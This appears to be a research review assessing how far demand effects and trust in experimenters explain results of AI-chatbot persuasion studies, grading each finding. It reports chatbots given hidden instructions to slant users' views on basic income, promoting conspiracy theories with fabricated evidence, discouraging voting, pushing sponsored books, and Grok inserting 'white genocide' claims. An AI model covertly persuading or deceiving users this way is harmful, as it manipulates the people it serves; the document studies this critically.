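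In the most extreme individual case, a participant began with 49% confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. The rating rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after a second chatbot corrected the false claims. The participant may have weighed each case sincerely, but we would expect the same pattern from someone who agrees with whoever spoke last.

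In the first experiment, correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Costello and colleagues conclude that the induced beliefs are reversible. This result is more vulnerable to demand characteristics than the persuasion effect is. Before the correcting chat, participants read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. By the final rating, they had good reason to know which answer the researchers considered right. Part of the fall may be genuine, since learning that the AI had probably made false claims gave participants a reason to reject what it said.

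### Beliefs and social media posts

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and rated how likely they would be to post it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably post something in favour of the conspiracy fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably post something against it rose by 22.2. When the chatbot had instructions to promote the theory, the proportion who would probably post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 with Grok 4, neither statistically significant, and did not change reliably with Gemini 3 Pro. That proportion fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions.

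Costello and colleagues use this difference as an argument against demand. They reason that demand would be equally strong for beliefs and posts, so if participants were only obliging the researchers, promotion should have shifted both. The assumption of equal demand is doubtful. Moving a slider towards a conspiracy theory is private and takes a second, whereas writing a post that promotes one means composing an argument for researchers to read and saying you would share it with people you know. A participant could therefore be willing to oblige the researchers on the slider but not in the post.

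The researchers' preferred explanation is that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe. This fits earlier findings that sharing falsehoods harms a person's reputation. It also fits the surprising finding that debunking shifted posts more than promotion did even among participants whose belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side. These people changed what they would say in public without reporting any change in what they believed. The debunking chat may have reminded them that others would think the theory foolish, which could happen just as easily on a real social network. Or it may have reminded them that researchers would read the post. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could have participants write posts, promise never to read them, and ask participants to report only whether they would share them.

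## Hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use

People usually open a chatbot for help with something like a holiday or a spreadsheet, so a company that wanted to sway their politics would have to slip its arguments into those conversations. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok did this blatantly, inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues tested a subtler version on people who used a chatbot for their own purposes for weeks. At the end, they also gave some participants a standard, openly persuasive conversation. It had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion, but it also gave participants far stronger cues about which answer was expected.

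### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot platform the researchers had built. The platform offered web search, voice and a choice of two language models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For four weeks, participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that the assistant would be familiar before the persuasion began. Their trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

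In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into two groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,738 used the ordinary assistant and 1,422 used one with an extra, confidential instruction. Participants could talk about whatever they liked and earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The confidential instruction told the assistant to argue against the participant's existing view of universal basic income, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant had no view. The assistant could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only after the conversation had turned to a topic like jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose basic income to give the assistant a good chance of success, since few Americans have settled opinions on it and it fits into more everyday conversations than abortion or immigration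 does.

At the end, participants answered three questions about basic income, chatted with a separate chatbot inside the survey, and answered the same questions again. For about 510 of the people who had used the ordinary assistant, this chatbot openly argued against their view. Everyone else had a placebo conversation about autumn. The researchers measured hidden persuasion from the answers before the chat, and overt persuasion from the answers after it.

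| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Movement on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Swing in an imaginary referendum | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the researchers detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys they ran during the study.

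The assistant had trouble finding openings to mention basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only about a third of the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and a list of suggested economic topics to the home page. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income to 60% of the group, but in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

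### The effect on people who heard the argument

An average over the whole group includes many people who never heard the argument, so it understates the effect on those who did. Comparing people who heard it with people who didn't would be misleading, because people who chat about wages and taxes probably differ politically from those who chat about recipes. Velez and colleagues instead used a method that keeps the benefit of random assignment.

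They began with the difference between everyone assigned to the slanted assistant and everyone assigned to the ordinary one (0.034 SD in the table). They then calculated how much assignment to the slanted assistant increased people's chances of hearing the assigned side argued, which was 51 percentage points among those who finished the final survey. This is lower than the 60% who came across basic income at all, because the assistant sometimes mentioned it without clearly arguing the assigned side.

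If the slanted assistant had no effect on people who never heard it argue, the whole 0.034 must come from the 51% who heard the argument because of their assignment:

0.034 = 0.51 × effect on those reached

effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

Without rounding, the result is 0.068 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. This is a complier average causal effect. It requires one more assumption, which seems safe enough, that nobody heard the argument only because they had the ordinary assistant.

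The assumption that everyone else was unaffected is less secure, because some of them saw a hedged mention that didn't count as arguing the assigned side. If those mentions also shifted opinions, part of the 0.034 came from people outside the 51%, and the 0.068 estimate is too high. Either way, hearing the argument in passing had a much smaller effect than the overt conversation.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

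The calculation separates receiving a political message from accepting it, a distinction the political scientist John Zaller made in 1992. A person can't accept a message they haven't received. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticises AI persuasion research for studying acceptance and taking reception for granted. In a typical experiment, everyone receives the message because researchers pay them to do so.

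Chen and colleagues measured both how much a chatbot persuades people and how many people will talk to one. In a survey experiment with 5,198 people on Prolific, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The team then bought advertisements on Meta's social networks offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

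The effect on a whole population is the share who receive the message multiplied by the average change among them. Applied to the basic income experiment, this splits the tenfold gap into two factors:

0.36 ÷ 0.034 ≈ (1 ÷ 0.51) × (0.36 ÷ 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5.3

Reception accounts for the factor of two, since everyone in the overt group heard the argument and only about half of the hidden group did. The larger factor reflects how people responded once they had heard it. Any demand effect would be part of this larger factor, because a participant who hears the message and simply gives the answer it calls for looks the same in the data as one who accepts it.

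### How much of the gap could be demand?

The overt and hidden arguments also differed in length, timing and the attention people paid to them. Any of these differences could produce a large gap even if every participant answered honestly.

The assistant's sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words in each hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People whom the hidden argument reached had about 2.7 such conversations on average, for a total of very roughly 150 words. That is about 70% of the overt dose, but the effect was only about a fifth as large, so the total number of words is a poor explanation for the smaller effect.

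How the argument is delivered may matter more. A sentence or two about basic income at the end of a reply about car insurance is easy to skip and gives the chatbot no chance to answer objections. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their chatbot lost its advantage over coached debaters when they restricted it to human speed and length, which also suggests that persuasion depends on concentrated argument. More passing mentions didn't seem to help. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant to raise the argument. The third with the most predicted openings received the argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger.

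The other obvious difference is delay. People in the overt group gave their ratings straight after the chat, while a participant in the hidden group might have read the assistant's aside in August and answered in late September. To see how much this mattered, the researchers looked at the 24% of respondents who had a conversation that gave the assistant an opening to bring up basic income within 24 hours of finishing the final survey. Among them, assignment to the slanted assistant had an effect of 0.099 SD, and the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD.

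| Group | Effect of hidden persuasion | Overt effect is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to it | 0.034 SD | 10.5 |
| Those who heard the argument because of their assignment | 0.068 SD | 5.3 |
| The same, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD | 2.6 |

The last row needs caution because participants' own behaviour during the experiment determined who was in it, and people who discuss the economy the day before a survey may be unusual. The researchers chose the analysis after the fact and warn against reading it as causal. The effect also appears to fade faster in this row than in other studies. Chen and colleagues' chatbot retained 57% of its effect after five weeks. If the overt effect faded at that rate, it would be about 0.2 SD five weeks later, three times the 0.068.

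If we take the 24-hour estimate at face value, 0.36 − 0.14 = 0.22 SD remains unexplained. If concentration and attention made no difference, demand could account for all of it, or about 60% of the overt effect. But they surely made some difference, so the true share should be lower, and it could be zero. The 60% upper limit is also uncertain, because the margin of error on the 0.14 runs from about 0.04 to 0.24, which puts the unexplained part between 0.12 and 0.32 SD.

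Participants who had the overt conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 SD higher than the placebo group did for "trying to persuade" them. For hidden persuasion, the difference from the control group was only 0.13 SD. Participants evidently knew that the overt chatbot was trying to persuade them, but mostly didn't suspect the hidden one.

People must notice a persuasion attempt for it to produce a demand effect, but noticing can also put them on their guard. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants what their campaign chatbot was trying to do, participants rated it about five points colder on a 100-point scale and were persuaded half as much. They still wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure. The 1.55 SD is therefore consistent with demand having inflated the overt effect or resistance having reduced it.

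One result counts against social desirability as an explanation. Supporting a guaranteed income for everyone arguably sounds kinder than opposing it, so people who want to sound kind should be easier to move towards it than away from it. But the overt chatbot moved supporters against basic income by 0.42 SD and opponents towards it by only 0.22 SD. A participant who simply followed the chatbot could still have produced either shift.

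### The group that would settle it

The experiment can't isolate the demand effect because the overt and hidden treatments differ in too many ways. A full-length hidden conversation would match the overt chat for words and timing, but people who recognise persuasion argue back more, so the comparison would still mix the demand effect with that resistance.

A better addition would be a second overt group. These participants would have the same conversation as the first overt group, then read a short, truthful notice before the final questions. They would see it only after the chat so that it couldn't change how they read the conversation. The notice would explain that the chatbot had argued against whatever view each person held, that many people in such studies keep their original answers, and that those answers are just as useful to the researchers. Half of the placebo group would read a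 version of the notice, in case it affects answers by itself.

Both overt groups would then have received the same arguments, at the same length, with the same attention and delay. If the notice reduced the effect from 0.36 to 0.25 SD, the 0.11 SD difference would be the part that depended on what participants thought the researchers wanted. Judging by the precision of the published estimate, a group about the size of the existing overt one could be enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.1 SD. As with any demand cue, the researchers would also need to check afterwards that the notice had changed what participants thought the researchers hoped to find.

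### What participants could still see

Hiding the persuasion didn't remove every cue to the study's purpose. Participants knew they were in a study, and the consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information. The weekly surveys included a question about basic income among questions on other policies. A participant whose assistant had twice brought up basic income could have connected this to the survey question.

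If some did and wanted to help, the 0.034 SD is too high, but not by much, since the whole effect is so small. The weekly question may have mattered more, because a participant who had recorded the same answer for weeks might hesitate to change it, whichever way they heard the case.

Other long field experiments have been far more transparent. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), all participants learned at the start that the researchers might ask them to follow political content creators, and 73% named the creators' effect on political attitudes as a likely reason for the study. To look for demand effects, the researchers checked official turnout records and found that 28% of participants had said they voted when they hadn't. People who misreport voting are presumably more inclined to give answers that look good. The treatment effects were nearly the same among them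 as among accurate reporters, which is mild evidence that a wish to look good didn't produce the results. Velez and colleagues recruited from voter files, so researchers could run the same check on a basic income study if they asked participants whether they had voted.

### The two pilots

In a pilot before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested partly hidden persuasion. They paid participants on their platform to discuss social media with the assistant. For some participants, the assistant had a confidential instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while for the rest it gave both sides. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD in the final survey, about nine weeks after the pilot.

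The pilot has an advantage over the usual placebo design because only the slant differed between the groups. Both groups did the same paid task on the same topic and then answered the same questions, so both could guess that the researchers cared about social media.

On individual questions, participants who had talked to the one-sided assistant agreed less that scientists consider social media harmful (by 0.19 SD) and that overuse harms young people (by 0.18 SD). Their agreement that social media does more good than harm overall rose by only 0.07. Someone trying to please the researchers would have had good reason to raise that last rating, since the statement was the assistant's conclusion. The pattern looks more like people absorbing particular claims, though the team didn't preregister the pilot.

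In the other pilot, 1,000 people on Prolific had a single conversation, which either challenged their view of basic income or was a placebo. DeepSeek V3.2 moved their views by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD, both well above the 0.36 SD among the voters.

One explanation for the larger effects among Prolific participants could be that these regular survey-takers are keener to give researchers what they want. Chen and colleagues compared their transcripts and concluded that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage with a chatbot than people recruited through Meta advertisements. Either trait could produce larger effects without demand characteristics.

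The samples also differ, which makes the numbers hard to compare. The voters had been answering a question about basic income for weeks, and had spent twelve weeks using a chatbot that mostly didn't argue with them. The two studies also standardized their effects using SDs from different samples. Randomly giving both kinds of participant the same conversation and questions, and reporting the results in scale points, would remove some of these problems, but it wouldn't show whether the remaining difference came from eagerness to please or openness to argument.

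### Why is so little AI persuasion visible outside studies?

During 2026, several writers asked why chatbots that out-argue professionals in experiments seem to have had so little effect on public life. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines the American midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that money, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations found a real audience.

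Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention and treat the chatbot as a trusted source by default. Tadepalli doesn't say whether this trust is in the experimenters or in chatbots generally.

The election evidence is weaker than it looks. An advertisement made with AI is still an advertisement, and doesn't test whether conversations persuade. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, which could easily hide a small effect in the other direction. Text conversations are a closer match, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns trying them, including that of a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". But with a 1.7% reply rate, even very persuasive chatbots would have been invisible. Suppose everyone who replied moved as much as participants in the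 overt basic income chat, where the imaginary vote shifted by 21 percentage points:

0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points among the voters contacted

Nobody would detect a swing of that size in an election result. We would therefore expect to see no persuasion if the laboratory effects were entirely real but hardly anyone replied, or if they were mostly due to demand characteristics, so we can't use the absence of visible persuasion to decide between the two explanations.

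Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuading someone is the "easy" part and getting their attention is the hard one. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, who works at the research organisation Forethought, draws a stronger conclusion, placing current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in a broad sense. Linch gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, but discusses exceptions, including the undisclosed Reddit experiment, in which AI accounts did much better than most human commenters.

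The basic income experiment supports Simon up to a point. Openings were scarce even though the researchers had chosen the topic for them, and they are scarcer for elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, six weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% of them concerned elections or voting. But scarcity explains only the factor of two. The people who did hear the hidden argument changed their views very little, so briefly getting someone's attention isn't enough to persuade them.

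A company could have its chatbot argue longer and more often, but that might annoy its customers. Even the restrained version made participants about 0.11 SD less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it.

These limits are tighter for politics than for subjects that users bring up themselves. When someone asks a chatbot which book to buy, it can slant its recommendation while still answering the question. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book, some of them with a chatbot that was promoting sponsored titles, and then decided whether to keep it or take $1 instead. After the researchers revealed the promotion and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. That drop may understate how many people would have chosen differently without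 the chatbot, since someone can like a book they were steered towards. It may also include a demand effect, because participants had just learned that the chatbot had manipulated them.

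## Which published results are most exposed

An exposed result is a finding of which demand effects or trust in the experimenters could explain a material part. One experiment can produce both exposed and well-protected results, so it makes more sense to judge individual figures than whole papers. Six questions help:

1. Is the wanted answer obvious to participants?
2. Is the outcome a self-report taken straight after the chat?
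3. Is agreeing free?
4. Did the chatbot argue in only one direction?
5. Does the effect depend on trust in the researchers?
6. Is the claim about an absolute size, or about a difference between similar groups?

Demand has more room to affect a result when the expected answer is obvious, when participants give their ratings immediately, when agreeing has no consequences for them, and when the study tests persuasion in only one direction. To judge the role of trust, it helps to ask whether people would still believe the same chatbot on a website they had never heard of. It also matters whether a paper claims an effect of a certain size or a difference between conditions, because a good comparison can protect a result that is exposed in every other way.

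### When demand cancels

In the invented nine-point study, three points came from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Call that chatbot B. Suppose that a stronger chatbot, A, argues for the same policy and raises support by 12 points compared with the placebo. If both chatbots make their aim equally plain, both figures contain the same three points:

| | Measured effect | Demand | Real change |
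|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A against placebo | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot B against placebo | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| A against B | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Both comparisons with the placebo are three points too high, but A's three-point lead over B is accurate. Percentages are less reliable. A looks 33% more persuasive than B (12 ÷ 9) but is actually 50% more persuasive (9 ÷ 6).

Demand effects don't cancel out if the stronger persuader also makes the desired answer more obvious. Suppose that 90% of participants notice the desired answer with A and 60% with B and that, as before, half of those who notice move ten points to oblige. The demand effect is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 points for A and 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 points for B. A's real effect is therefore 7.5 points, and its real lead over B is 1.5 points, half the measured lead.

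Comparing two chatbots removes demand effects only if both argue for the same side. If they argue for opposite sides, the effects add up. For example, if participants in each group move three points toward their chatbot's side to be helpful, demand accounts for six points of the gap between the groups.

Trust multiplies the effect of the arguments, so subtracting B's effect from A's doesn't remove its influence. Suppose people outside the study would respond two-thirds as strongly to the same arguments. A's effect would then fall from 9 points to 6 and B's from 6 to 4, which would shrink A's lead from 3 points to 2, but A would still be 50% more persuasive than B.

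Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons of AI with human persuaders and found an average difference of 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Demand characteristics could have inflated both effects equally without changing this difference, so it can't be used to measure how persuasive either was. The pooled studies also include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Attitude shifts measured against a placebo

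The absolute effects reported in the largest set of experiments are a good example of results exposed to demand characteristics. In British studies of 19 models and 707 political positions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 points. They estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move attitudes by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

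Participants could tell which position the chatbot was arguing for, answered immediately afterwards, and could agree without consequences. The positions were politically balanced, so a general tendency to give left-wing or right-wing answers would largely average out, but a tendency to agree with the chatbot would not. In the meta-analysis of explicit cues, telling people the hypothesis moved their responses by 0.21 SD on average. On a scale with an SD of 25 points, that would be about 5 points, or more than half of the 9.4-point effect.

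The 15.9 and 26.1 come from a combination of conditions that the researchers chose by searching for the largest reported shifts. If some conditions produced larger shifts because they made the wanted answer more obvious, the search would have favoured them. The people who started out disagreeing also had the clearest cue, since the chatbot contradicted what they had just written.

The best defence of the absolute figures is that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later. If that part was real, demand made up at most around 60% of the original effect, and probably less, since people also forget arguments. Participants also stayed for seven turns on average when they needed only two to collect their fee. This suggests real interest in the discussion, but it could also reflect demand, since Orne's volunteers also did far more than the minimum when they spent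 hours on pointless arithmetic.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tracked the position that participants expressed in each message they sent to a chatbot. Their messages moved towards the chatbot's side from round to round in every condition, though more slowly on a political topic than on a non-political one. This shows that the movement isn't just an effect of the final rating scale. The messages are weaker evidence about private opinion, because participants may have conceded points to the chatbot out of politeness.

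In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points and opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. Participants gave their views on a five-point scale immediately after the chat.

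Several features of this experiment leave room for demand effects. The chatbots argued for only one side of each issue. The placebo group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page instead of talking to an AI, so the comparison can't remove even the general effects of talking to one. The researchers also turned the five-point answers into a yes or no, so a participant who moved from neutral to mild support out of politeness counted as a conversion.

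The second experiment fixed one of these problems by having the chatbots argue against each participant's view, but participants could still move toward the chatbot's position, whichever side it took, because they thought the researchers expected it.

The researchers' strongest reply is that the chatbots also beat campaign advertising. A 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for in-state tuition raised support by 13.5 points, 6.8 fewer than the chatbots did. Both argued for the same answer, so comparing them should remove some of the demand effect. However, the typical chatbot wrote 614 words in a conversation that required participants to keep replying. A short video is much easier to ignore, so the chatbot probably gave the stronger demand cue.

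The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault stopped the advertisement from appearing. Chen and colleagues used a figure from an earlier study, in which the advertisement moved opinion by 9.7 points. Reweighting that study to resemble the new sample reduced the figure to 5.9. The chatbots' lead is 3.9 points before the adjustment and 7.7 after it. Both estimates compare results from separate studies, so participants were not randomly assigned between the chatbots and the advertisement.

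### Elections and a chatbot described as neutral

The instructions given to participants matter a great deal in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, and accounts of them conflict. Nature Asia reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the paper's supplement, the researchers told participants in the American experiment that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". They revealed at the debriefing that the AI had instructions to promote a candidate. The supplement is the better evidence because it sets out the procedure itself.

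This cover story probably reduced demand but also increased trust in the chatbot. People who think a study is about how humans and AI interact have less reason to think that the researchers want them to change their vote. But the researchers also told participants that the chatbot was impartial, when it was in fact advocating for a candidate. In the campaign experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, telling people about the chatbot's position and hidden aim halved its effect. An assurance of neutrality gives people the opposite impression, so it could plausibly have increased the effect substantially. Participants may have stopped believing the assurance once the chatbot began praising one candidate, though they could also have taken the praise as an impartial verdict.

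One referee suggested in the *Peer Review File* that people might see an AI discussing policy as more objective than a human. Such trust would also exist at home, where a chatbot's user may assume that it has no side, but the user would not have the researchers' assurance.

The American effects were small, with preferences moving by about three points on a 100-point scale. The share who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people whose chatbot supported her than among those whose chatbot supported Donald Trump. Because the chatbots argued for opposite candidates, any demand effects in the two groups would both widen this gap. If about 1.5 people in every 100 in each group named their chatbot's candidate just to be obliging, that would account for the whole gap.

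Effects in Canada and Poland were larger, so they are harder to attribute to demand characteristics. In the Canadian experiment, a chatbot supporting Mark Carney raised the share of participants who would vote for him by 8.4 points, and one supporting Pierre Poilievre raised his share by 9.8. In Poland, the increases were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

The American experiment also contains a useful test unrelated to candidate preference. The chatbots had instructions to discourage their candidate's opponents from voting, for instance by arguing that a single vote would make no difference. Participants who followed the chatbot would have lowered their stated chance of voting, and they had plenty of room to do so because the typical participant began at 100%. Instead, the average rose by 0.4 points among Harris supporters and 0.2 among Trump supporters, though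 neither change was distinguishable from zero.

This is decent evidence against blind compliance. It doesn't rule out demand effects, because voting is a civic duty and people may dislike telling a researcher they plan not to vote. The chatbots may also have argued for abstaining less openly than they argued for their candidate.

In Canada, some chatbots promoted Poilievre with facts and evidence, while others used analogies and general praise. His share of the vote rose by 7.2 points after the first kind of conversation and by 2.5 after the second. If participants could recognize the chatbot's aim equally well in both, demand explains at most about a third of the 7.2-point rise. But facts made no clear difference to the vote for Carney or for either Polish candidate, so this is weak evidence for a general limit on demand effects.

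A separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics used an unusually good placebo. The control group talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them that cats are better than dogs. This controls for any general effect of an AI trying to persuade people, but not for the effect of knowing which side of the psychedelics question the chatbot was arguing for.

The main defence of the American result is again that it lasted. About 84% of participants returned, and Lin and colleagues estimated that roughly a third of the effect remained after 41 days. They based this estimate on how well the size of each person's immediate shift predicted their later one. The usual risk is that people repeat an answer they first gave to please the researchers. The estimate can also be above zero when the chatbot's effect has gone, because a person's second and third answers both reflect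 the same underlying opinion. The researchers ran simulations that they say support the method.

Lin and colleagues also point out that their effects are larger than those researchers typically find for video advertisements. If advertising experiments create about as much demand, this comparison is less exposed to it than the three points alone. But the advertising figures come from other studies, with different participants and procedures, so the demand may have differed.

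### Differences between models, instructions and training

The best-known findings of Hackenburg and colleagues are mostly comparisons, which are much less exposed. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024. Telling a chatbot to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.4.

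Participants in these comparisons went through the same procedure, answered the same questions and were randomly assigned to one of two chatbots. The researchers argue that relative effects should generalise from their sample even if absolute effects don't. Their argument concerns the make-up of the sample, but it also applies to demand characteristics, provided that both groups received the same cues.

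The smallest models may have given participants weaker cues about the wanted answer. A model with half a billion parameters can struggle to keep to an argument, so participants may not have worked out which side its message supported. Part of the apparent benefit of size would then come from bigger models making the wanted answer clearer. In two of the three studies, the researchers asked participants whether the messages had argued for or against the position. Comparing the models on this question, and repeating the analysis with only the models whose side nearly everyone recognised, would show how much this affects the results.

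The instructions also differed in how soon they made the chatbot's aim obvious. One set, based on a campaigning method called deep canvassing, told the chatbot to ask open questions and listen before offering arguments. It persuaded people less than the plain instruction to be persuasive, possibly in part because it gave them a weaker cue to the chatbot's aim. But another set, which told the chatbot to behave like a professional advocate with "knock-down arguments", made the aim very obvious and still did worse than the instruction to use facts. An obvious aim therefore can't be the main reason some instructions worked better than others.

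The results on training need more caution. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a participant's rating the most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised the persuasiveness of the open models by 2.3 points. But the second model learned from the changes participants reported. If some replies make people feel they ought to agree, it will learn to pick those as readily as replies that really persuade.

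The selected replies contained 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points (1.15 × 0.3). The rest could come from better arguments or from plainer cues. Asking the question again some months later, in an unrelated survey, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

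In the model comparison by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 persuaded people most on both issues. On college tuition, it moved 22.4% of people into support, compared with 18.8% for Grok 4, the least persuasive model. Both argued for the same side in the same survey, and no model refused to do so in any conversation, so there is no obvious reason for one to have produced much more demand than the other.

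A comparison can be unaffected by demand and still fail to hold in another study. Chen and colleagues copied the exact wording of Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Demand is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the studies, because the instruction's effect seems to depend on the model.

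### Debates that participants are trying to win

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) avoided much of the usual problem with demand characteristics by having 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each person a side, regardless of that person's own view, and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents of each kind received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

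The researchers told participants to be as persuasive as possible and not to worry about whether their opponent was human. A helpful participant would therefore try to win. Giving in would look more like failure than cooperation, so demand effects could easily have made both kinds of opponent look less persuasive than they were. Participants' opinions tended to harden towards the side they had argued in every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with personal information.

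People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal information had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated an ordinary human. The researchers calculate from this that, when the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) = 64% of the time. GPT-4 without personal information had no statistically significant advantage.

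The cues were not quite equal, because about three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI and could have guessed that the study was about AI persuasion. But 48% of those who debated a human also thought their opponent was an AI, so the share holding this belief differed by only about 27 percentage points between the groups. People who held it had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position. Even if the belief caused that whole increase, a 27-point difference in how many people held it would raise a group's odds by only about 9% (1.37^0.27 ≈ 1.09), compared with the 81% in the result. Adjusting for the belief reduced the 81% to 70%.

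Trust in the experimenters is also a minor concern, because the researchers didn't vouch for anyone's arguments and participants knew that each debater had been assigned a side.

Chance is a bigger threat to this finding than demand characteristics. The 95% confidence interval for the 81% runs from 26% to 161%. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it, but that result came from a calculation error, and in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) the difference is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat ordinary human debaters, but it doesn't show that the personal information was the reason.

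### The grades

The table grades these results and the main ones from earlier sections. The grades are this report's judgement, based on the six questions and the tests each study allows. "High" means demand or trust could plausibly explain at least a third of the figure. "Low" means they probably explain too little to change the conclusion, and "medium" covers everything in between.

| Result | Demand | Trust | Main reason |
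|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: policy attitudes, conversation against placebo | High | Medium | Obvious aim and a free, immediate rating, though part of the effect lasted a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: differences between models and instructions | Low | Low | Same side and same procedure, with some doubt about the smallest models and the special training |
| Chen and colleagues: chatbots against placebo | High | Medium | Placebo without a chat, and one small step could count as a conversion |
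| Chen and colleagues: chatbots against an advertisement | Medium | Medium | Same side, but the chat was longer and harder to ignore |
| Chen and colleagues: differences between models | Low | Low | Same side and same survey |
| Lin and colleagues: American election | High | High | Effect of about three points, from a chatbot that researchers called neutral |
| Lin and colleagues: Canadian and Polish elections | Medium | High | Larger effects, from a similar procedure |
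| Salvi and colleagues: GPT-4 with personal information against humans | Low | Low | Participants were trying to win, and the human debates had the same format |
| Velez and colleagues: one overt conversation about basic income | High | Medium | Strong cues, and up to about 60% of the effect has no other firm explanation |
| Velez and colleagues: eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Low | Low | Few participants suspected anything, and the effect is close to zero anyway |
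| Costello and colleagues: reducing conspiracy beliefs | Medium | Medium | Most of the effect disappeared when the chatbot gave no facts |
| Costello and colleagues: promoting conspiracy beliefs | Medium | High | Participants accepted false claims that they couldn't check during the chat |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: AI against expert human persuaders | Low | Low | Both argued for the same side, and participants didn't know which they had |
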